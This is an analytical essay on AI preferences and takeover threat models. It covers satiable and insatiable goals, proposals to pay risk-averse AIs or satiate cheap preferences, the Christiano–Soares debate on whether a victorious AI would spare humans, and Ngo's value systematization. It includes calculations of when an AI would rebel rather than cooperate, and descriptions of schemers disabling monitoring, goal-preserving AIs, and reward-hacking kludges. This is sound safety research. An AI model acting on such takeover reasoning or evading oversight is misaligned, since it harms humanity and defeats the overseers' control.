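Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a general argument of this kind in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person's desire for oxygen can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen canisters. The desire to make the world better is much harder to satisfy, and someone with both desires will always have a use for more resources. Similarly, if the output of a single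 power station satisfied nearly all of an AI's preferences, one preference that wasn't satisfied would be enough for it to want the rest of the universe.

The formula above supports this for components that add up. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that messy goals are no safer than simple ones, because the more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one is hard to satisfy. If an AI's goal had 100 components, each with an independent 2% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be about 87%. However, the components of a trained system's goal might not be independent. If the system learned all of them from tasks with a clear end point, they might all be satiable for the same reason.

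The argument also assumes that no other component offsets the gain from using more resources. Suppose an AI gains 0.001 for each unit of resources it uses, but loses 0.002 for each unit it takes without permission. It has an insatiable component, but it will still take nothing without permission. A penalty that grows at least as fast as the benefit of taking resources is enough to prevent the taking, even if it isn't an absolute prohibition.

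Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a goal that can be completely achieved gives an AI some use for spare resources, because the AI can always make success more certain. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking the paint and build defences against anyone who might ever want the car to be blue. Like the AI with the oak tree, it values each plan by its probability of success.

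But the gains soon become extremely small. Suppose each unit of resources divides the risk to the car by ten. The fourth unit raises the probability of success by 0.0009, and the twenty-first raises it by 9 × 10⁻²¹. An AI that cared about nothing else would still acquire the twenty-first unit and every unit after it, but almost any competing preference can stop it. If it also gave a weight of just 10⁻¹⁵ to leaving a certain forest standing, it would not cut the forest down for a sixteenth unit, which would add only 9 × 10⁻¹⁶.

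### Ceilings and risks

A ceiling on the value of a component has a similar effect. Suppose an AI values y squiggles at y/(y + 10⁶), which is always below 1, and already has a billion of them. Its utility is about 0.999, so filling the whole universe with squiggles could add only about 0.001. If expanding carried more than a 0.1% risk of losing everything, the AI would prefer not to expand. An AI with linear utility would accept almost any risk for a large enough gain.

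Whether this helps us depends on which option the AI thinks is riskier. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a satisfied AI to fear that humans will build a rival superintelligence, or that aliens will arrive millions of years from now. A cautious AI with those fears may expand to reduce the risks of staying put. A ceiling makes an AI unwilling to gamble for more, but it doesn't make the AI care about what it destroys while getting enough. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI content with a few solar systems would begin with the Earth's resources, and might not bother to keep the planet habitable.

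The proposal by Forethought to make AIs risk-averse about resources uses a ceiling deliberately. The recommended utility function for wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

An AI with this function makes the same choices between gambles no matter how rich it already is. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise if it cooperates. Rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5, because the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)), which is more than 0.5 once the offer reaches about $394, or about 10 cents a day spread out over time. An AI with linear utility would need an offer of about 98% of the universe, since 0.51 × 0.98 is about 0.5.

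The exact curve isn't crucial. If the 0.01 were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be good value for the work of a very capable AI. If the 0.01 were ten times larger, the AI would care so much about small, safe gains that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than accept the $394 deal. Forethought's proposal also fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, which Forethought accepts might be true of extremely powerful AIs.

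A more basic difficulty is that making one component of a goal risk-averse achieves very little if another remains linear. Suppose the AI's goal is the function above plus a tiny weight for each paperclip, and that a successful takeover would let it make 10³⁰ paperclips. No ordinary payment can make cooperation worth more than 0.51, while the takeover attempt is worth 0.5 plus half the weight times 10³⁰. The AI therefore rebels if it gives each paperclip a weight of more than 2 × 10⁻³².

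Because of this problem, Forethought would pay AIs in money or computing time instead of points that developers control. An AI could be risk-averse about points and still want paperclips without limit. But money and computing time help with almost any goal, so an AI that was risk-averse about them while valuing paperclips linearly would have to be irrational, or mistaken about how many paperclips its money could buy. Forethought conjectures that training would change what the AI values before it made the AI irrational. That seems reasonable for goals that affect choices during training, but less convincing for a component like y in the earlier formula, which makes no difference until the budget is enormous.

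Some early evidence comes from Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make risk-averse choices when the stakes were low, and tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% with training on examples of good answers, 52% with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% with adjustments to the model's internal activations. The risk aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the effects also appeared in four other models.

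A model that takes the gamble three times in ten isn't safe, and Zhang and colleagues agree that the method isn't consistent enough to rely on. These models also had no real chance of taking over anything. Still, the results count against the simplest pessimistic view, that caution learned with small sums would vanish with large ones.

### Satisfying the cheap components

If some of an AI's unwanted preferences are satiable, developers could satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends this for preferences that take few resources to satisfy. For instance, an AI might want a high score from whatever program grades its work. Developers could promise it a near-maximum score on every task as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. They wouldn't have to use that score to train the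 deployed AI.

An AI's desire for a high score can be compared to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger doesn't stop them from being good people when they have enough food. An AI that badly wants a high score and can't be sure of getting one honestly has a reason to cheat. If it already has the score, its other motives matter more, and these may include a real desire to help. That could be especially valuable in safety research, where developers often can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

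Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among things that take few resources to provide, and adjust the reward until the AI was indifferent. An AI that wanted only such things would then have no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep their promise to reward it. If it was 80% confident, it would need a chance of success above about 79%.

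The main danger comes from the components that are still unsatisfied. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose goal has two parts, an easily satisfied desire for reward with a weight of 0.9 and an ambitious part with a weight of 0.1. Once the AI has all the reward it wants, it can only improve the ambitious part, so at the margin that part's weight of 0.1 acts like a weight of 1. However, Redwood Research adds that the AI could still lose its reward. Suppose a successful takeover would satisfy both parts, for a total of 1, and failure would leave it with 0. Cooperation gives it 0.9, so it rebels only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation gave it nothing, it would rebel at any chance of success.

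This calculation caps the value of the ambitious component at 0.1. If its value instead grows linearly with resources and the universe is large, no cheap reward can outweigh it, just as no ordinary payment could outweigh the paperclips. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method wouldn't work indefinitely as AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity, and that developers would have to be fairly confident that the remaining preferences weren't worse than the ones they had satisfied.

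It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. Redwood Research tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and refused both options in the other. Two trials are little evidence, and an AI with an unwanted preference might hide it because it expected developers to disapprove. Readers of the proposal's drafts also disagreed about whether a satisfied AI would stop trying hard at its work.

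### Would a tiny weight on human welfare save us?

Suppose an AI has taken over and most of its values are worthless to humans, but it does care about us very slightly. Would it let us live? Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated this in the comments on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*

The essay is about an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity. It has no reason to leave us alone just because there is more energy elsewhere, since it can use the Earth's energy too. Soares recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The AI could also kill us by enclosing the sun. And humans might build another superintelligence, which would threaten the AI in a way that humans alone do not.

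Christiano's main objection was that Soares hadn't put numbers on any of this. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources by killing us. Keeping the Earth habitable would probably delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake, even a very weak preference about humans would determine whether it killed us. Humanity would willingly spend more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on many things, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that most people don't believe in.

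We can write down what this requires. Let the AI's other goals be linear in resources and worth 1 if it has everything within reach. Let w be the weight it gives to the survival of present-day humans, counted as all or nothing. Sparing us uses up a fraction f of its resources and increases its risk of losing everything by δ. Provided these numbers are small, it spares us if

w > f + δ.

Christiano puts f between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹. He also thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Given these figures, a weight of a hundred-millionth would be more than enough.

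For a weaker AI, δ could be much larger. If leaving humans alive gave it a 1% chance of losing the conflict, it would spare us only if w were above 0.01. This fits Christiano's view that wars between AI systems, and AIs too weak to take over without killing many people, are more likely to kill us than a secure AI that wants our atoms.

Christiano's argument also depends on how the value the AI places on human lives grows with the resources spent on them. If that value were linear, at 99% of the value of squiggles per unit of resource, we would get nothing. If the AI valued both in proportion to the square root of the resources spent on them, our share would be roughly the square of our relative weight, so we would need a relative weight of about a millionth to get a trillionth of the universe, and about 30 times that to get a billionth. Christiano therefore has to assume that the AI's concern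 for us is satiable, or at least strongest for the first small amount. His human examples are mostly like this. People who want to protect a forest generally have a particular forest in mind, and don't want as much forest as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't dispute the arithmetic. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still expect a bad outcome. They argue that an AI with some human-like values is different from an AI with all of our values at a low weight.

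An AI's slight preference for humans might not protect them, because something else might satisfy it with fewer resources. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to humans, but expects it to build an "optimized facsimile". If a simulation of a contented person counts just as much as a real one and takes half the resources, an AI that values the saved resources linearly will choose the simulation, however small the saving. Christiano's argument requires the AI to care about the people who already exist, so that a substitute would not satisfy the preference.

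A second reason is that the AI's other preferences may also concern us. Humans who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise have some changes to make. If u is what it would gain by altering or replacing us, the condition becomes

w > f + δ + u.

When f and δ are both around a billionth, u may well be the largest term on the right, since it comes from the same collection of small preferences as w. Christiano argues that tiny preferences outweigh what an AI would lose by sparing us, but he recognizes that this applies equally to tiny preferences that would be bad for us, since an AI might care slightly about our surviving or slightly about our dying. The outcome then depends on whether w is larger than the other small terms, and neither side has a way to measure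 that.

Yudkowsky and Soares think w would have to represent exactly the right sort of concern. An AI that wanted to give people what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. An AI that cared about what we want would avoid these outcomes, because we don't want them, if its concern included our views about how it should help us, but it could easily acquire a cruder concern from its training.

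The two sides give very different probabilities. Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and says he can't see a case for anything like 99%. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". None of these figures comes from a calculation. They can differ so much because, under the inequality, a change of a few billionths in either w or u could reverse the outcome, and nobody has estimated w or u for any AI.

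Soares admits that he hasn't thought much about whether humanity might keep an asteroid or a place in an alien zoo, because he is mainly concerned with what happens to the rest of the universe. By Christiano's figures, an AI that spared us would still keep at least 99.9999999% of it.

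## Whether learned goals would be decomposable

The weights in these calculations come from goals that somebody wrote down as sums, whereas a trained network's goal takes whatever form the network learns. Ngo expects learned goals to be sums because sums are simple, and he is clearly right in one respect.

### How much a sum saves

If its utility function is additive, the agent that cares about ten yes-or-no questions needs even fewer than twenty numbers to represent it. Eleven are enough, compared with 1,024 without additivity. They are the utility of the world in which every answer is no and the amount that each yes adds to it.

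The saving is far larger for goals about big places. Suppose the universe has 1,000 regions, and ten yes-or-no questions describe each one.

| What the goal is like | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Any utility function at all | about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| A sum over regions, with a different rule for each region | about a million |
| A sum over regions, with one rule for all of them | 1,024 |
| The same, where the rule is itself a sum over the ten questions | 11 |

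In an earlier debate with Ngo about utility functions, a commenter described decomposable goals as sliding a window over the world, scoring whatever is in it, and adding up the scores. A window one moment wide gives the reward functions used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and a window one person wide gives utilitarianism. Because the same rule applies everywhere, adding more regions doesn't lengthen the goal's description, which helps to explain why Ngo thinks a goal about the whole lightcone can be simple.

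Additive goals are also easier to learn. Anyone who knew a goal was additive over the ten questions could work it out completely from the utilities of eleven well-chosen worlds.

### Short goals that aren't sums

Replacing "the sum over regions" with "the value of the worst region" would leave the last three rows of the table unchanged. The new phrase is about as short and also allows the same scoring rule everywhere, but it isn't additive. If two regions each score 0 or 1, the worst region scores 1 only if both do, as with the pair of shoes.

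An AI that scored each region by its number of squiggles and cared only about the lowest score would spread squiggles evenly over everything it could reach, since any region it neglected would lower the overall score. So it would fill the universe with squiggles even though its goal isn't additive. If it cared only about the highest score instead, it would pack one region with squiggles and use the others only as a source of materials. These two goals are about as simple as the goal of maximizing the total number of squiggles, so we can't use simplicity to predict which one an AI would learn.

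Some non-additive goals are simpler than nearly all additive ones. "All ten answers are yes" takes one short sentence to state, while an additive goal with ten unrelated weights takes ten numbers. Specifying an arbitrary utility function takes 1,024 numbers, but many functions that aren't sums have much shorter descriptions. Even a function that lets every pair of questions interact takes only 56 numbers, the original 11 plus one for each of the 45 pairs.

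Ngo's closest example of a network finding a simpler way to represent what it knows is grokking, in which a network that has already fitted its training data suddenly gets much better at new cases after a lot more training. The usual explanation is that training tends to produce simple solutions. But researchers first reported grokking in small networks that learned tasks such as clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The simple solution to that task is not a sum of separate scores for the two numbers, because adding 5 lowers the number on the dial from 9 to 2 but raises it from 1 to 6.

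Sums might still have an advantage in training that is unrelated to their length. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each in a direction that improves its score. If the score is a sum over regions, an improvement in any region raises it, whereas if the score is the value of the worst region, only an improvement in that region does. The network therefore gets much less information from each attempt in the second case. This would favour additive rewards, but a network trained on one need not acquire an additive goal.

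### Compressing a goal without changing it

One of the readers who thought that compression should preserve a goal gave the example of an AI that has to pick a number from 1 to 10. It wants the number to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once the AI is intelligent enough to have the concept of an even number, it can store its goal as "pick an even number". This description is shorter, but the AI still makes the same choices. On this view, a smarter AI's goal looks simple only because the AI has better concepts to describe it with.

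Ngo answered that this works only when the old goal fits the new concepts. Suppose someone who believes the earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep the same goal, he would have to keep in mind a detailed picture of an imaginary world where the laws of physics are different and photographs from space are faked. Adopting a similar goal, such as going to the poles or into space, is much simpler. Ngo thinks the same happens, less dramatically, with concepts that turn out to be messy. Air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, so someone who cared about air would have to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts, and might end up caring about gases in general.

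The reply shows that learning can change a goal, and the commenter agreed that several old ideas might merge into one new one. But the reply doesn't show that the new goal will be more decomposable. If someone who wanted to explore the edge of the earth decides to go into space instead, the new goal is no closer to being a sum than the old one was. Ngo's examples also depend on a goal's central concept no longer making sense. Most of what people want from an AI involves concepts such as honesty and health. These are messy, but a more intelligent system would presumably understand them better than we do.

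### Features that cover large areas

One commenter objected to the idea that the most decomposable goals concern microscopic things, because networks designed to evaluate a picture piece by piece don't end up focused on tiny patterns. A convolutional network, the classic design for recognizing images, applies the same filters to every patch of a picture. Each layer combines the results of the layer before, so features in the deeper layers cover large parts of the picture and respond to things such as dogs. The commenter therefore expected an advanced AI's goals to concern large structures whose parts interact.

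Ngo replied that the network's representation of a dog includes the neurons for fur, mouths, noses and barking as well as the one that responds to dogs. If it were only that one neuron, Ngo argued, every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and replied that someone who sees an animal in the street and wonders whether it will bark needs to know little more than that it is a dog.

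They were really disagreeing about how much of the network to count as part of the goal. Let f be the part that turns observations into features, and U the part that scores those features, so the value of an observation o is U(f(o)). f may have billions of parameters, while U may be a single weight on the dog feature. If the network needs f anyway to predict what it will see, adding a goal of caring about dogs takes only one more parameter. Caring about human flourishing might not take many more parameters, if the network has learned a good feature for it.

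Ngo says something similar in his account of value systematization. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximizing intelligence" or "maximizing power" could be fairly simple goals for it, and "maximizing human flourishing" might be nearly as simple. If so, small regions have a much smaller advantage than his argument for squiggles suggests. A goal made of weights on features would be decomposable over features, but the scores of different places could still combine in various ways. Designers of image networks commonly combine neighbouring patches by taking their average or maximum, and only the average is additive.

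Another commenter doubted that a goal about the universe would be simple for a network. A network turns digital inputs into digital outputs, and the pressure towards simplicity acts on that process. "Continue this text plausibly" can be a simple description of the process, but "arrange the matter in the lightcone in a certain way" can be one only if the network has already learned what matter is, where it is, and how its outputs affect it. A different commenter asked why a system that only answers one class of questions would have goals about the world, since the machinery for pursuing them would make it more complex without improving its answers.

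This objection is strong for a network that only labels pictures, but much weaker for an AI that carries out long projects. Such an AI needs a detailed model of the world, so a goal expressed in terms of that model may add very little to it. But the goal could also be about something other than physical stuff. One reader expected advanced agents to care about the behaviour of abstract algorithms, which would lead them to fill space with computers instead of squiggles.

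### From compressed minds to systematic ones

Later in July 2024, Ngo revised his first premise to account for the time it takes to derive facts from a theory. In theory, one could deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but this would be far too slow to help anyone cook dinner. Intelligent minds store many facts they could work out, because looking them up is quicker. Learning a simple theory may therefore increase the total amount a mind stores, since it keeps the theory as well as the facts.

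Ngo's example is a park ranger who knows a lot about the animals in her park and then learns about evolution. She still knows that a certain bird has bright feathers, but she can now recognize them as a costly signal, and she can make better guesses about newly arrived species. Ngo calls her knowledge more systematic, meaning that she could rederive more of the details from a few simple, high-level ideas. He compares a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs, not one with few employees. His revised claim is that greater intelligence makes representations more systematic, though he says he can't yet justify it rigorously.

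This gives him a better answer to the objection that smarter animals have more complex goals. A mathematician may want to prove thousands of theorems that a dog couldn't conceive of, but these wishes could all come from a few basic ones. Ngo also has a new argument that goals will become systematic along with beliefs. An agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. If it pursues its goals hard, it will keep running into cases that its concepts don't clearly cover. It can either decide each case arbitrarily, which makes its goals ever more complicated, or look for a general principle.

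The principle could also be a strict priority instead of a sum. "Never lie, and otherwise do whatever helps most" settles every conflict between honesty and helpfulness, but no weight on honesty can reproduce it if the amount of help at stake has no limit. A mind can also settle conflicts by learning exceptions. A commenter compared this to chess, quoting the player Josh Waitzkin on how he learned the game. Beginners learn a value for each piece and can judge a position by adding up the values. As Waitzkin improved, he found that rooks work better with bishops than with knights, while a queen and knight tend to be better than a queen and bishop. Eventually a piece had no value for him apart from the pieces around it.

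Adding up the point values of chess pieces is a good approximation for a player who can't keep track of how the pieces interact. A stronger player can, and so has less need for it. This counts against a general tendency for smarter minds to evaluate things additively. However, chess players want the pieces only in order to win, so the example shows expertise about means, not about final goals.

### An AI that protects its goals

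The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that an AI with a goal has a reason to prevent that goal from changing, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. An AI that cared about ten things and realized that more thinking might reduce them to one could decide to think differently, even if that made it somewhat less capable. This reason doesn't depend on which goals are simple, and it doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more intelligent. Ngo adds that the objection mainly counts against squiggles, since an AI could just as well protect a complicated bad goal.

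This led him to ask what an ideal agent would be like if it valued keeping its existing goals as much as simplicity. In *Distributed vs centralized agents*, published in February 2026, he contrasts the usual picture of an agent that maximizes expected utility with a "distributed" agent whose parts act with more autonomy. He thinks centralized agents are more efficient, while distributed ones cope better with unforeseen situations. He hopes to describe an agent with both advantages, but says a formal definition of distributed agents still needs a lot of work. He also notes that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression.

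The parts of a distributed agent can cooperate without adopting a common goal. Ngo's example is an honesty box in a small town, where a farmer leaves out vegetables and trusts customers to pay. The farmer and the customers have different goals but share a rule about how to treat each other. If an AI's motivations worked like this, it might be a mistake to ask whether its utility function is a sum, because it wouldn't have a single utility function.

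Wei Dai, whose earlier work questioned whether value must add up across worlds, replied that agents with the same values would have a large advantage because they have no reason to lie to each other. A group of such agents might outcompete the rest, or agents with different values might agree on a compromise. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the compromise would be a weighted sum of their utilities. Agreement between agents could therefore produce a goal that adds up over components, for reasons unrelated to compression. That goal would include everything the original agents cared about, though perhaps with very small weights.

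Ngo answered that sharing values isn't enough for trust. Two AIs with identical goals might each be unsure that the other's goal is the same, so each would rather keep resources than hand them over. Dai argued that people pay into the honesty box because stealing could damage their reputation, and doubted that such habits would matter much when the stakes were very large. Neither gave evidence about AIs, and whether AIs would trust each other may depend on how easily they can inspect each other.

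### What else training selects for

Simplicity is only one influence on which motivations come out of training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, starts instead from how an AI behaves while it is being trained. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, puts the central question in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are whatever inside an AI drives its actions. Which patterns lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns? It describes three kinds that would do well:

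- Fitness-seekers want to have influence once the AI is deployed, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the particular tests it will face.

In the ideal case, all of these behave the same way during training, because one way of behaving earns the most reward. They behave differently in deployment. A schemer might disable the systems that humans use to monitor it, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from anything that worked in training.

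Under the model, Ngo's argument is most plausible for schemers. Selection for behaviour barely constrains a schemer's long-term goal, so a slight preference for simple goals could determine what it is. Selection does constrain a kludge's aims, which survive because each of them affects what the AI does. Training may also never determine how a kludge's aims combine. An AI that flatters people in conversation and cheats on tests when programming rarely has to choose between the two, so it could lack any fixed weighting of one against the other.

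Ngo uses the term "value concretization" for a process that would make goals narrower instead of broader. Suppose an AI has learned to acquire resources in general, and further training puts it in situations where money is the only resource. Wanting money then gets as much reward as wanting resources, and if it is the simpler goal, the broader one may disappear. In the same way, training might remove a schemer's hidden goal, because an AI that directly wanted to help people would get the same reward without the extra reasoning. Pressure towards simplicity can therefore work against the drift that Ngo's argument predicts, although training alone can't distinguish a hidden goal from an equally simple helpful one.

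*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also warns that the model leaves out what an AI concludes when it reflects on its own motivations, which "might be the dominant cause". It predicts that culture will matter too once AIs have better memory and more contact with each other, just as much of what humans want comes from culture rather than selection among our ancestors. If reflection dominates, the best available evidence may be what happens when people reflect on their own values.

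### Do people simplify their values?

Ngo says that people who systematize their values trade off simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians put simplicity first, and he compares their theory to relativity, which gave clear answers where older physics had none.

He cautions that the example may not extend far, since people seem to feel the strongest urge to systematize in morality. Hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from first principles. He also suggests that AIs may systematize less than humans do. Human brains have to simplify because their size and experience are limited, and an AI with more of both would have less need to.

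Much of the urge may come from education. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people stories about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody, and asked whether they were wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania often said that an act bothered them but was permissible because no one was hurt. In one story, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it. Among the students, 73% tolerated this, and they were the only one of the study's twelve groups in which a majority did. When Haidt asked working-class adults outside a nearby McDonald's why such acts were wrong, many were baffled that he needed a reason.

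Haidt attributes the difference to culture. If he is right, systematizing one's values is a habit that some societies teach, so it is poor evidence of what intelligence does by itself. But language models learn from a lot of writing by people with this habit, so they might pick it up anyway. Also, the students' principle that nobody should interfere with an act that harms no one else is simple and applies everywhere, but it isn't a sum that someone could maximize.

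Ngo claims that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence. The closest research is on a different question, whether people think it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) found that people who were more reflective on a short reasoning test were more willing to say yes. This is consistent with Ngo's claim, but Kahane and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who accept such sacrifices tend to identify less with humanity as a whole and are more inclined to endorse egoism. Accepting the sacrifice is therefore a bad measure of utilitarianism, and it is no evidence of what people think about hedonium.

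Surveys of philosophers don't show a strong trend towards hedonism either. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, about three in ten respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. The survey also asked about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences. About 13% would enter it, and about 77% would not. Someone who thought only pleasure mattered should want to enter, at least for her own sake, so most people who have spent their careers reflecting on philosophical questions evidently still value other things.

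### How often people break independence

Economists have much better data on whether people add up value across possible worlds. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a version of Allais's choices with smaller sums, in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the same as the first, but with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. 61% of people gave the most common answer both times, which violates independence.

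The rate of violations depends on who is choosing and how much money is at stake. Huck and Müller (2012), in *Allais for All*, gave similar choices to students and to a representative sample of the Dutch population. Violations were about 15 percentage points more common in the general population than among the students, and were especially common among people with little education. They were less common with small prizes than with Allais's millions, which few people have experience of handling.

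This is some of the better evidence for a link between sophistication and decomposability, but it concerns only decomposability over possible worlds. The students who obeyed independence could still have valued equality, variety, or having exactly one of everything.

### Philosophers on adding up value

Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from that sum, and he called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that bare consciousness and a beautiful object that nobody ever sees each have little or no value, but that a person's conscious appreciation of the object can be very good. He also thought that a crime and the criminal's suffering are both bad, but that adding deserved punishment to the crime might make the whole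 less bad.

Moore himself turns his examples back into sums by counting the whole as an additional part. The total value is then the value of the object, plus the value of the consciousness, plus whatever their combination contributes. But this extra term depends on both the object and the consciousness, so one still cannot score the parts separately. With enough terms of this sort, one can write any utility function as a sum, but describing it can again take 1,024 numbers rather than 11.

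Shelly Kagan's 1988 paper *The Additive Fallacy* attacks a common way of arguing in ethics. A philosopher describes two cases that are identical except that in one a man drowns a child and in the other he lets the child drown. If the men seem equally wicked, the philosopher concludes that killing is never in itself worse than letting die. Kagan points out that this assumes each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, whatever else is true of it.

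The factors might multiply instead. Suppose killing someone has a value of −10 and letting someone die has a value of −4, and that self-defence multiplies either value by zero. Killing is then 6 points worse than letting die in ordinary cases, but no worse when the person is a murderous attacker. An additive theory has to make the difference the same in both cases. Taking logarithms, as before, can't turn this product into a sum, because zero has no logarithm. Kagan is writing about whether acts are right, not how good a universe is, but an AI that learned its values from human moral judgments would learn from examples like these.

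John Broome gives a careful defence of adding in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Many apparent counterexamples concern fairness or equality. Suppose two equally deserving workers do the same job, and only one gets a bonus. Broome argues that the unfairness is bad for the worker who is treated unfairly, so it counts towards how well off that worker is. The sum over people can then still hold, whereas it would fail if the inequality were bad over and above how well each worker does. He defends adding across possible worlds in the same way, so when Diamond's doctor tosses a coin, the fair chance it gives each patient is part of the outcome.

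Broome also responds to the worry that redescribing outcomes can make any preference look consistent. He allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, outcomes can differ in whether a patient had a fair chance, but not in whether the doctor tossed the coin on a Tuesday. He is more doubtful about adding up the value of each moment in a life, because how the life develops may matter too.

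If Broome is right, a sensible moral view can be a sum over people. But each person's score in that sum depends on facts about others, since the second worker's score depends on the first worker's bonus. The calculation in which one design gets all the resources requires a squiggle's score to stay the same wherever it is and whatever else exists. Broome's defence of sums therefore doesn't make such a goal more likely.

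## Experiments on the preferences of language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a utility function by giving them thousands of choices. Larger models chose more consistently and came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. Researchers have since disputed how well a single utility function describes such answers. Either way, these results are about how models add up value across possible worlds. They don't show whether a model adds up value across places or across the things it cares about.

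### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and repeated it with the options swapped. Since 500 descriptions make about 125,000 pairs, they asked about only a selection, favouring pairs where the model's preference looked close.

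They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation around it, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the gap between the averages is 2, it should choose x about 98% of the time. The scale therefore comes from how reliably the model chooses. Two outcomes end up far apart if the model nearly always picks the same one, and close together if it wavers.

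A model that answered at random would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

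A consistent ranking need not be simple, so this result does not by itself support Ngo's claim that intelligence simplifies goals. An agent that gave 500 unrelated numbers to the 500 outcomes and ranked them by those numbers would never produce a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, again more accurately in larger models. This is a weak kind of decomposability over features. If one feature responds to matching pairs of shoes, a weighted sum of features can represent the shoe-wearer's goal, even though his goal isn't a sum of separate values for each shoe.

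### Lotteries and their outcomes

Some of the options were lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were any other option, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. They also used events whose probabilities the model had to work out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner if a Democrat wins.

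In both cases, the average error fell as models became more capable. When models had to infer the probabilities, the correlation between their error and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.676, so differences in MMLU scores accounted for about 46% of the variation in error. This is a fairly strong trend, but a correlation doesn't measure how large the error still is in the best models.

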